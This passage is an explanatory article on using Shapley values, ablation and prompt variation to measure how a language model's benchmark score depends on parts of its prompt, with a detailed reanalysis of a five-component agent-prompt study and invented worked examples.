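# Shapley values and prompt variation as measures of how a language model's performance depends on its input

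## What does it mean for a model's score to depend on part of its prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a written input, called the prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, and repeats until the answer is complete. The quality of the answer depends on the prompt, and two families of methods measure that dependence. The first runs the model on many combinations of the prompt's parts and divides the result among those parts using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages what a part contributes over all the orders in which the parts can be added. The second systematically rewords the prompt or alters the task and records how the result changes.

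Shapley values and prompt variation both treat the model as a closed box. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) compare experiments with prompts to behavioural science and contrast them with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the neurons and parameters inside a network. A behavioural experiment uses only the model's input text and its output text or probabilities. It can show that an instruction raises a score, but not how the network's parameters produce the increase.

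### Prompts, components and scores

A prompt that tests a model on school mathematics might contain an instruction to reason step by step, two worked examples, a sentence that sets the format of the final answer, and the question. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes most prompting strategies as templates in which the surrounding text stays the same and each test question fills a slot. Agents, models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, have longer prompts, which software assembles. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says these prompts include the task description, a system prompt (standing instructions that apply throughout), a catalogue of tools and a record of the steps so far.

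A component is a part of the prompt that an experimenter can include, leave out or replace as a unit, such as an instruction, an example, a tool description or a single word. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt with five components that the experimenters can switch on and off independently. The prompt is for a model that checks the output of a website security scanner for false alarms. Its components are a guide to the layout of the web pages, a note on where evidence of each kind of attack should appear, a checklist against unsupported conclusions, a warning about misleading text on the page, and a rule for abnormal server responses.

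Five components, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the prompt. Each version corresponds to a combination, the set of components present in it, which game theory calls a "coalition". The version with every component absent is the reference prompt, the zero point for measuring what the components contribute. It can still include the question, since the model needs something to answer.

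The score is the number the experimenter measures for a prompt. It usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. For a single question, the score can be the log-odds of a particular answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 0.5 and about 1.39 when *p* is 0.8.

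A model's score depends on a component of its prompt if some change to that component, with everything else held fixed, changes the score. Everything else includes the steps between the prompt and the score, which Verma (2026) describes in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The model generates text, a small program called an extractor picks out the final answer, and a scorer compares that answer with the key. Verma had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and then applied three different extractors to the same stored responses. Accuracy was 54.59%, 87.87% or 90.37%, depending on the extractor. An experiment on the prompt therefore has to use the same model, extractor and scorer throughout.

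A seemingly trivial change to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's score. In another of Verma's experiments, the prompt contained five solved examples followed by a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When only the order of the examples varied, accuracy across 1,000 questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This was a single trial of five orders on one small model, so it can't be used to estimate how much order matters on average, but it does show that the model has no single MMLU score. Verma advises reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", meaning a statement that a particular model produced a particular number under particular conditions.

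An agent's test conditions include its harness, the software that builds the prompt, passes on tool calls and decides when to stop. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, under one harness and 55.4% under another. The six leading models on the same leaderboard differed by only 4.9 points under the first harness. Changing the harness changes the tools and control software as well as the prompt's text, so the prompt alone cannot account for the 9.5-point difference.

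Other measurements have found smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. A few models still moved by up to seven ranks, because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a shift of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough. The effect of a prompt therefore needs to be measured for each model and task. Even when the effect is small, a score belongs to the model and prompt together.

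### Three ways to change a prompt

An experimenter can do three quite different things to a prompt, and each answers a question of its own.

Removing a component shows how much its presence contributes to the score. If removing the worked examples lowers accuracy on the mathematics test from 0.8 to 0.7, then the examples contributed 0.1, given the rest of the prompt.

Replacing a component of the prompt with an equivalent wording changes only the phrasing or layout, not the task or the information. For example, "Solve the problem" might become "Find the solution", or a colon might become a line break. Such replacements test whether the score reflects the task or the way it is presented. A competent human examinee would hardly notice these changes. If they change a model's score a lot, its score under one wording is a poor guide to its score under another.

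Changing the task's content alters what the model has to do or what the right answer is. The experimenter puts new numbers into the problem, reverses a relation, or asks for the opposite operation, and checks whether the model's answers change accordingly. This gives evidence about what information the model uses and how far its success extends. Holtzman and Tan describe an example from work by McCoy and colleagues on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding text in the same cipher, though the two tasks are nearly the same for a person who knows the rule.

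Removing part of a prompt can accidentally change the task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed three components in turn from an arithmetic problem about workers and a puzzle, drawing five answers each time. All five answers changed without the requirement to convert units, but only one of the five changed without the puzzle's size and the workers' rates. Removing these figures left no arithmetic to perform, and the model fell back on small round numbers of hours, which mostly matched its original answer. The count of changed answers therefore makes the figures look almost irrelevant, even though the task could not be done without them.

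Scores are similarly easy to misread when part of a prompt is replaced. Several researchers have tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, by altering the instructions in its prompt. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes deleting an instruction, which removes information, from substituting a misleading one, which removes nothing but contradicts the task. A drop in score after deletion measures how much the instruction helped, but the same drop after substitution may mean that the model followed the new instruction.

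### Performance and capability

People usually want to know what a model can do, and a score is only evidence about that. Performance is the score an experimenter observed with a particular prompt and settings. Elicited performance is the best result anyone has obtained so far by searching through prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. A claim about capability is an inference from these results to cases nobody has tried.

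A model's performance can differ enormously from its capability. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K twice with the same prompts and scoring rule, changing only the maximum number of tokens per answer. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Both numbers are correct reports of performance, but the lower one is almost no evidence about the model's arithmetic, because the limit cut off every response. The higher one shouldn't be called the model's capability either, since another prompt might do better and the test covers only one kind of problem. As Holtzman and Tan remark, success at adding one-digit numbers does not imply success with three digits.

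Less drastic problems can also make a failure ambiguous. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that an agent may fail because the task was unclear or the harness was broken, as when a task description omits a file path that the grading program assumes. The prompt can also affect the score through the extractor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gave ten models the same cybersecurity questions without examples, with four examples, and with a request to reason first. Scores on the best and worst forms differed by 7 percentage points for the median model and by 40 for the most affected model. The extractor accepted only the final line, so a model that named the right attack technique one line earlier got no credit. Some of these differences may come from where the answer appeared, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

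Carro and colleagues distinguish the system that a capability claim is about from the operational context of the evaluation, such as the tools, sampling settings and token budget. The prompt doesn't fit clearly into either category. If a model scores 0.4 on a set of problems without hints and 0.8 with them, those are its performances under the two prompts, and its elicited performance is at least 0.8. Whether it "can do" the problems depends on what the hints supply. The model still has to solve the problems itself if the hints only remind it to check the units, but not if they contain half of the solution.

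### Why removing one part at a time fails

An ablation study measures what each component contributes by deleting the components one at a time and noting how much the score drops. It takes little compute, but it gives wrong answers in simple cases. Suppose the prompt for the problems just mentioned can include two hints, A and B, and the score is 0.4 with neither and 0.8 with both. Together the hints add 0.4, but how much each contributes depends on the score with one hint alone, as two invented cases show.

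| Hints in the prompt | Score if either hint suffices | Score if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case, A might state a formula and B might be a worked example that uses it. Deleting either one leaves the score at 0.8, because the other still carries the information. Both hints therefore look worthless, but an engineer who deleted both for that reason would lower the score by 0.4.

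In the second case, A might give a formula with an unknown constant and B the value of that constant, so neither hint helps without the other. Deleting either one lowers the score by the full 0.4. The two losses add up to 0.8, twice the gain from having both hints, because the method counts the same gain once for each hint.

Adding each component to the reference prompt, instead of removing it from the complete prompt, does not solve the problem. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding parts of its input, gives formulas for both procedures. If *v*(*S*) is the score of combination *S* and *N* is the complete set of components, then removing component *i* measures *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*), and adding it measures *v*(*i* alone) − *v*(nothing). Applied to the hints, the second formula credits each with 0.4 where either suffices, for a total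 of 0.8, and with zero where the model needs both. Removal makes the same two errors in the opposite cases. The two procedures agree, and their results add up to the true total, when every component has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt, for instance if each hint always added 0.2. Sun and colleagues likewise criticize ordinary ablation studies for assuming that effects are additive, and their own design also removes components jointly.

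Hiding one input at a time can fail to show that a result depends on its inputs, a problem that predates language models. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates it with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so hiding one value at a time makes both seem irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead observe the output for every subset of the inputs.

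Real prompts show signs of the same dependence among their parts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) studied prompts that were irrelevant to the task but raised the accuracy of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a reasoning benchmark. The best of these prompts shared seven components, including a role, a tone of voice and a prohibition. When the experimenters added these components one at a time, two of them lowered accuracy, but removing any one of the seven from the complete prompt also lowered it. A component that lowers accuracy at one stage and raises it at another has no single effect that a one-at-a-time test could measure. The study covered only one model and one benchmark, so we can infer little from it about how common such prompts are.

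Leaving out one example at a time takes less computation than the Shapley value and is sometimes good enough. *PIAST* (2025), a system that writes prompts automatically, has to find the most harmful of the solved examples in a prompt and discard it. For this task, the simpler method worked about as well as the Shapley value on several classification benchmarks, with a clear gap on one. The method only has to rank the most harmful example last, so its estimates of the effect sizes can be wrong.

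With two hints, a careful reader could spot the problem from the four scores alone, but this doesn't work for larger prompts. Ten components have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and removing one component at a time covers only eleven of them, counting the complete prompt. Finding out whether two components duplicate each other, or whether three work only together, requires scores for other combinations. A factorial experiment measures every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each new component. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a compromise for four components of a coding agent, which uses eight of the sixteen combinations, chosen so that the joint effect of any pair cannot be mistaken for the effect of a single component. Even the full table of scores does not determine how much of the 0.4 belongs to hint A. That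 requires a rule for dividing a joint gain, such as the Shapley value.

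## How does the Shapley value divide a score among the parts of a prompt?

A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the components can enter the prompt. Two hints, A and B, have two possible orders. If either hint is enough on its own, A adds 0.4 to the score when it enters first and nothing when it follows B, so its Shapley value is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. If the model needs both hints, A adds nothing when it enters first and 0.4 when it follows B, so its value is also 0.2. B has the same value as A in each case, so the two values sum to the 0.4 that the hints together add to the score.

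Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for splitting a sum that a group of players has earned together, when everyone knows what each smaller group would have earned. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where marginal worth means what the player adds by joining. In a prompt, the components replace the players and the score replaces the earnings.

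### Orders and combinations

Let *v*(*S*) be the score of combination *S*, as before, and let *n* be the number of components. In a given order, let *P* be the set of components that come before component *i*. The Shapley value of *i*, written φ(*i*), is

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

The sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *P* ∪ {*i*} means *P* with *i* added. The difference in brackets is the change in score when *i* is added to *P*, and dividing by *n*! turns the sum into an average.

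These orders are the sequences in which components are added, not their positions in the text. Five components have 5! = 120 orders but form only 32 prompts, and an experimenter normally keeps the components of each prompt in a fixed arrangement. Moving a component within the text is a separate change that can itself alter the score.

Many orders lead to the same comparison. If *i* arrives after A and B, it makes no difference which of those two came first, or in what sequence the rest arrive later. When *s* components precede *i*, they can arrive in *s*! sequences, and the components that follow *i* can arrive in (*n* − *s* − 1)! sequences. Collecting the orders that share a comparison gives the form over combinations:

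φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every combination *S* that lacks *i*, and *s* is the number of components in *S*. With five components, the fraction is 1/5 when *S* is empty or contains all four others, 1/20 when it contains one or three of them, and 1/30 when it contains two. There are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 combinations of sizes 0 to 4, so each size has a total weight of 1/5. The value is therefore easy to work out by hand, by averaging the component's effect within each size and then averaging the five results.

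This sum includes both one-at-a-time measurements. The alone effect is measured by adding a component to the reference prompt, and the left-out effect by removing it from the complete prompt. In a five-component prompt, these two comparisons have two fifths of the total weight, and the other 14 share the remaining three fifths.

The formula needs a score for every combination of components, so for long prompts researchers estimate the values by sampling orders or fitting a regression. The formula also assumes that every combination is a possible prompt, which is false if two components exclude each other, such as a formal and a casual version of the same instruction. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) adjusts the weights for such cases, so that a component's value averages its effect only over the prompts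 that can contain it.

### Four properties that only this rule has

Other rules also distribute the whole gain, such as giving every component an equal share or dividing the gain in proportion to the effect each component has alone. The case for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the usual four conditions. Shapley himself used three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.

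The efficiency property requires the components' Shapley values to add up to the difference in score between the complete prompt and the reference prompt. If four components together raise accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8, their values must total 0.4.

A component that never changes the score, whatever else the prompt contains, must have a Shapley value of zero. Game theorists call it a null player or dummy. A polite closing line might be one, if accuracy is the same with and without it in every combination of the other components. But a component with a value of zero may still raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, because the gains and losses can cancel.

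Symmetry requires two components to have equal values if swapping one for the other never changes the score. Their length and content don't matter, so a one-line formula and a page-long worked example have the same value if each changes the score by the same amount when added to any combination of the other components.

Additivity applies when one score is the sum of two others. Suppose a test has 60 algebra questions and 40 geometry questions, and the score is the number of correct answers. A component's value on the whole test must equal its value on the algebra questions plus its value on the geometry questions. If the score is accuracy, the whole-test value is the average of the two values, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. A pass/fail score can't be divided this way because it is not a sum over questions.

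A short proof shows that only one rule meets these conditions. Suppose a simple table of scores gives a prompt *c* when it contains every component in a certain group, and zero otherwise. Components outside the group don't affect the score, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to total *c*. In a group of three, each member gets *c*/3. Any table of scores is a sum of simple tables like this one, plus a constant for the reference prompt, so additivity fixes each component's value as the sum of its shares in those tables.

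Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the conditions determine the Shapley value even when they are applied only to the given game, the smaller games inside it, and the sums and differences of these. For a prompt, the smaller games are the score tables that remain when some components are permanently absent. An experimenter with one score table can therefore use additivity without considering unrelated tables.

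### From explaining an output to explaining performance

The rule reached machine learning as a way to explain single predictions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the inputs of a statistical model as the players and the model's prediction for one case as the score. For a model that predicts whether a patient's cancer will return, the inputs might be the patient's age and the size of the tumour. Most such models can't run with an input missing, so the method fills the gap with values drawn from other cases and averages the predictions. Each input's contribution is its share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

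Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this method and several others together under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing explanation methods had a common form, a baseline number plus one contribution for each input. Within that form, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. The baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction. An input that is missing from the case contributes nothing. The third property, consistency, is that if an input's effect is at least as large in a new model as in the old one, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall. Consistency replaces additivity in Shapley's list, a substitution that Lundberg and Lee take from a 1985 result by Young. It is also easier to defend than additivity, because if an update to a language model made worked examples more useful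 in every prompt, a measure that showed their contribution falling would be hard to take seriously.

Explaining an output differs from explaining performance. Suppose a misleading hint pushes a model towards a wrong answer. The hint has a large positive Shapley value if the score is the log-odds of that answer, but a negative value if the score is accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, used Shapley values to explain performance rather than outputs, in a method called SAGE. They choose a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions, and average it over a dataset. The score of a combination of inputs is the amount by which it reduces this loss, compared with always predicting the average. By additivity, an input's value for the whole dataset is the average of its values for the individual cases. In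 the same way, a prompt component's value for accuracy over 100 questions is the average of its values for each question, which may differ widely or even have opposite signs.

Covert and colleagues also found that the values cannot be negative if the model makes the best possible use of its inputs and the loss is one of two standard kinds, because such a model can always ignore information that doesn't help. But an unnecessary instruction may distract a language model, and negative values are common in experiments with prompts.

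Experimenters can choose components of any size. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats single adjectives as the players, screens 100 of them, and uses the accuracy of the model's answers as the score. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divide an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and run all 16 combinations. When a module is absent, a small model, Llama3-8b, does its work, so the values measure how much better the tested model does each job than Llama3-8b. The same module would have a different value if another model were the reference.

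### All 32 combinations of five agent instructions

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the score of every combination of five components, so readers can check the calculation by hand. The components are passages of instructions in an agent's prompt. Planning tells the model to work out what information it needs before each action. Tool use defines three commands, which let the model search, look up a keyword and submit an answer. Memory tells the model to keep a record of confirmed facts and missing information, but does not give it a separate place to store them. Structured reasoning tells it to write the evidence, the gaps and the next step under separate headings. Reflection tells it to consider, after each result, whether it is making progress.

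Liu ran all 32 combinations on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open models from Meta, and selected combinations on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, and GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The GSM8K score is accuracy. Liu tested each combination on 100 questions per benchmark, with at most four steps per question.

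The main table comes from one run of the 8B model on HotpotQA. Language models pick tokens partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices, so a different seed can change the score. Liu therefore repeated 16 of the 32 combinations with ten seeds each, but only for this model and benchmark.

In the main table, the reference prompt scored 0.047 and the complete prompt 0.210. Tool use was by far the most useful component, and its Shapley value follows from 16 comparisons. With nothing else present, it raised the score from 0.047 to 0.284, a gain of 0.237. With one other component present, it added 0.194 to planning, 0.105 to memory, 0.118 to reasoning and 0.162 to reflection, which average 0.145. Over the six pairs of other components its mean gain was 0.151, and over the four triples it was 0.170. Added last, it raised the score from 0.027 to 0.210, a gain of 0.183.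 The Shapley value is the average of the five figures:

(0.237 + 0.145 + 0.151 + 0.170 + 0.183)/5 = 0.177

The same calculation for the other components gives the last column below. The alone and left-out effects come from the same run.

| Component | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
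| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | +0.283 | +0.204 | +0.164 |

The score rose by 0.210 − 0.047 = 0.163 from the reference prompt to the complete prompt. The Shapley values add up to this total, apart from a rounding difference of 0.001. The alone effects add up to 0.120 more than the total, and the left-out effects to 0.041 more.

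The two simpler measures can also mislead about individual components. Memory helped slightly on its own, but the complete prompt did better without it. Planning looks almost harmless in an ordinary ablation, with a left-out effect of −0.003, but it lowered the score in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The Shapley value can also fall outside the range of the other two columns. For structured reasoning it is lower than both, because reasoning did little or nothing for most of the combinations in between.

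Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the value of the five components. This figure is tool use's value, 0.177, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all five. Tool use accounts for about 109% of the actual gain of 0.163, because planning and memory have negative values that reduce the total. Liu gives a 95% confidence interval for planning of −0.055 to −0.003, so its negative value is unlikely to be due to which questions were in the test. Memory's value is too close to zero to determine its sign.

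### The same components on another task and a larger model

The GSM8K values below are Liu's. The values for the 70B model are arithmetic from the 32 scores in the paper's second table.

| Component | 8B, HotpotQA | 8B, GSM8K | 70B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 | +0.302 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 | −0.001 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 | −0.010 |
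| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 | −0.023 |

Tool use ranks first and planning last in all three columns, but the order in between changes. Reflection added almost nothing to the 8B model's score on HotpotQA but ranked second on GSM8K. The best combination on GSM8K was tool use, reasoning and reflection, which had an accuracy of 0.430, compared with 0.240 for the complete prompt. The first two columns use different scores, and the tool-use instructions also differed between the benchmarks, so we can't conclude that tools matter slightly more for arithmetic.

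On the 70B model, the complete prompt scored 0.372 and tool use alone scored 0.369. Adding reflection to tool use raised the score by 0.072 to 0.441, the best in the table, and adding reasoning as well left it unchanged. On the 8B model, adding reflection to tool use had lowered the score by 0.072.

The 70B model's Shapley value for reflection, −0.001, does not show this. Reflection raised the score in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and a plain average of all 16 would be about +0.017. It lowered the score by 0.022 when it was the only component and by 0.057 when it was added to all the others. Those two comparisons each carry one fifth of the weight, enough to cancel the net gain from the other 14. The formula gives them that weight because each is the only comparison with its number of other components, regardless of whether anyone would use those prompts.

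### What a value near zero can hide

On the 8B model, reflection's Shapley value of +0.004 also averages effects of very different sizes. In the single-seed table, adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.072, while adding it to planning, tool use and reasoning raised the score by 0.107. Adding it to all four other components made no difference to three decimal places. Reflection raised the score in ten comparisons and lowered it in five.

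The ten-seed repeats cast doubt on part of this pattern. Reflection still harmed the prompt with tool use alone, but the mean loss was 0.040 rather than 0.072. Adding reflection to planning, tool use and reasoning had raised the score by 0.107 in the single run, but over ten seeds it lowered the average by 0.011, from 0.181 to 0.170. Single-run effects look so large partly because tool use alone scored 0.284 in that run, well above its ten-seed average of 0.233, so every addition to it appeared more harmful than it was.

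Liu argues more generally that the effects of these components depend on their context. The argument starts with diminishing returns, where a component adds less to a large combination than to a smaller one inside it. In the main table, 183 of the 325 comparisons that could break this pattern did so (56%). Noise could produce a similar figure, because if each component had a constant effect, noisy scores would make it appear to add more to the larger combination about half the time. Liu accepts that the 56% is indistinguishable from chance and relies instead on the sizes of the effects. In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component that hurt the smaller combination helped the larger one, though none of the 20 is statistically significant on its own after correcting for the number of comparisons.

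The scores also don't justify concluding that context hardly matters. Liu fitted an equation in which each component has one constant effect, found that it explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and inferred that developers can assess components independently. A calculation from the same table, however, shows that tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation. The constant effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the rest. The equation fits well mainly because tool use matters so much, so the good fit is weak evidence that the smaller effects are independent of one another.

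### Measuring what components do jointly

Since the Shapley value is 0.2 for each hint in both invented cases, it cannot tell redundancy from mutual need. The Harsanyi dividend can. Named after the economist John Harsanyi, it is the part of a combination's gain that remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller combinations inside it. For a single component, the dividend is simply the alone effect. For a pair, it is

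*d*(A, B) = *v*(A, B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(nothing)

When either hint is enough, this is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. The result is negative because the hints overlap, so together they raise the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. When the model needs both hints, it is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = +0.4, because the score rises only when both are present.

The dividends are the numbers *c* in the proof that only one rule meets Shapley's conditions. A component's Shapley value is its effect when used alone, plus half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of every triple, and so on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a feature's contribution this way and derive the usual formula from it. The sum is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for a hint that suffices alone and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for a hint that needs the other. These different situations give the same value because dividing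 the dividends into equal shares discards the information that distinguishes them.

For a triple, the dividend subtracts the pairs and adds the single components back. In the 8B model's HotpotQA table, the largest joint effect that Liu reports involves tool use, reasoning and reflection. Their three-way dividend is

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 − 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 − 0.047 = +0.174

The numbers are, in order, the scores for all three components together, the three pairs, the three single components, and the reference prompt. Liu reports +0.175, calculated from scores with more decimal places.

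The three components together score 0.271, below the 0.284 of tool use alone, so a positive three-way dividend does not mean that the full combination is the best choice. The dividend is positive because all three pairs have negative dividends: −0.119 for tool use and reasoning, −0.075 for tool use and reflection, and −0.048 for reasoning and reflection. If combining all three produced no further interaction, these losses would add up and the score would be 0.097. The three-way dividend is the observed score minus that prediction, so most of it is recovery from the losses predicted from the pairs.

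The estimate is also very uncertain. Liu's 95% interval runs from +0.004 to +0.352, or from almost no effect to twice the estimate, and it reflects variation between questions but not between seeds. The four combinations in the calculation that include tool use were also run with ten seeds, and their contribution to the dividend falls from 0.126 in the single run to 0.045 with the ten-seed averages. On GSM8K the dividend was about +0.01, and calculating it from the 70B scores gives −0.054. Liu calls the effect exploratory, and these figures give little reason to expect it elsewhere.

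### Choosing components by their values

A prompt that keeps only the components with positive values will not necessarily perform well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, warns against assuming that it will, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who found that Shapley's conditions do not by themselves make the values suitable for selecting a subset. A component's value is an average over many combinations, including poor ones, but the choice of a prompt depends on how the component performs alongside the others that are kept.

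In Liu's tables, the rule would keep tool use, reasoning and reflection on HotpotQA with the 8B model, a combination that scored 0.271 against a best score of 0.284. On GSM8K it would drop only planning and score 0.420, against a best of 0.430. On the 70B model it would keep only tool use and reasoning, which scored 0.391, while adding reflection would have raised the score to 0.441. In every case, the selected prompt scored higher than the complete prompt in the run that produced the values, but lower than the best one. Yang and colleagues report more optimistically that combining modules with high values consistently improves an agent. In their design, every module replaces a working one, so a component is less likely to be purely a distraction.

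Another approach is to build a prompt by adding whichever component helps most until no addition helps. Liu calls this unreliable, claiming that on GSM8K, adding any single component to tool use lowers its accuracy from 0.220. But in the paper's own table, adding reflection raised accuracy to 0.330, and then adding reasoning raised it to 0.430, the best result, so a stepwise search could have found the best combination.

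### The limits of the evidence

The study's best-supported finding is that the 8B model answered HotpotQA questions better with tool use alone than with all five components. Over ten seeds, it averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.023). Excluding the run that had suggested the comparison raises *p* to 0.046.

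Liu's broader claim is that in every setting some smaller combination matches or beats the complete prompt. This is weaker than it sounds because there are 31 smaller combinations, and when scores are noisy, the best of them will usually beat the complete prompt by chance, even if the components make no difference. On the 70B model, the gap between 0.441 and 0.372 came from one seed and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The GSM8K and Qwen results also come from single seeds.

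On Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model in the study, the pattern disappeared. Liu tested eight combinations, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The paper also mentions a 5% loss from adding memory, which is impossible within so narrow a range. A plausible explanation is that better models are less easily distracted by unnecessary instructions, but testing one model on one benchmark can't establish this. Eight combinations are also too few to calculate exact Shapley values.

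Two of the paper's checks show less than Liu claims. One check replaced the components with meaningless text of equal length to rule out prompt length as the cause. The padded prompts scored about 0.03, roughly as low as prompts without tool use. The informative comparison would have kept tool use and added padding. Another check reworded the instructions in three ways. Tool use alone beat the complete prompt each time, but the ranking of the six tested combinations changed considerably. Liu describes the ranking of the components by Shapley value as stable under rewording, but the check tested only six of the 32 combinations, which is too few to determine those values.

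Tool use has the largest value in every column, but its instructions include the command for submitting an answer, so a model without them has no defined way to finish the task. The effect is clearest on GSM8K, where the five values add up to 0.240, exactly the accuracy of the complete prompt. By efficiency, the reference prompt must therefore have scored about zero. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, reached 93.18% on the same benchmark with an ordinary prompt and enough room to answer. It is therefore more likely that Llama-3.1-8B scored zero because its answers did not count than because it could not do the arithmetic. Liu acknowledges that the value of tool use combines the benefit of the tools with access to the submission command. Separating them would take a sixth component, or a reference prompt that already explains how to submit.

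## Which choices does the result depend on?

Tool use had the largest Shapley value in Liu's agent experiment partly because the reference prompt did not tell the model how to submit an answer. The Shapley formula can divide any table of scores, and those scores depend on what the experimenter counts as a component, what stands in for an absent component, and what scale the score is measured on. When the score is accuracy, they also depend on the set of questions.

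### One prompt, several rankings

Suppose a physics problem comes with three hints. Hint A states a formula, hint B works through a similar problem, and hint C explains how to convert the units. The score is the probability that the model answers this one problem correctly. To leave out a hint, the experimenter deletes it and puts nothing in its place. The scores below are invented.

| Hints in the prompt | Probability of the right answer | Log-odds |
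|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B and C | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| A, B and C | 0.98 | 3.89 |

On the probability scale, the Shapley values are 0.15 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.24 for C. On the log-odds scale they are 0.72, 1.15 and 2.02, so B now ranks above A. Adding B to a prompt that already contains A and C raises the probability by 0.08, from 0.90 to 0.98, but raises the log-odds by 1.69, because the same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1. Probability suits an experimenter who cares how often the model will be right, and log-odds suit one who cares how strongly each hint influences the answer.

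Suppose the experimenter replaces the formula with the sentence "Use the standard formula" instead of deleting it. If the model knows the formula, it does just as well with that sentence as with hint A. Hint A's value falls to zero, B's is 0.04 and C's is still 0.24, so A drops from second place to last. The reference prompt now scores 0.70, which leaves only 0.28 to divide among the hints.

The experimenter could also treat A and B as a single component. On the probability scale, with absent hints deleted, the pair then has a value of 0.29 and C has 0.19, so C no longer ranks first. The pair's value is higher than the sum of A's and B's separate values, 0.24, because prompts that contain only one of the two drop out of the calculation.

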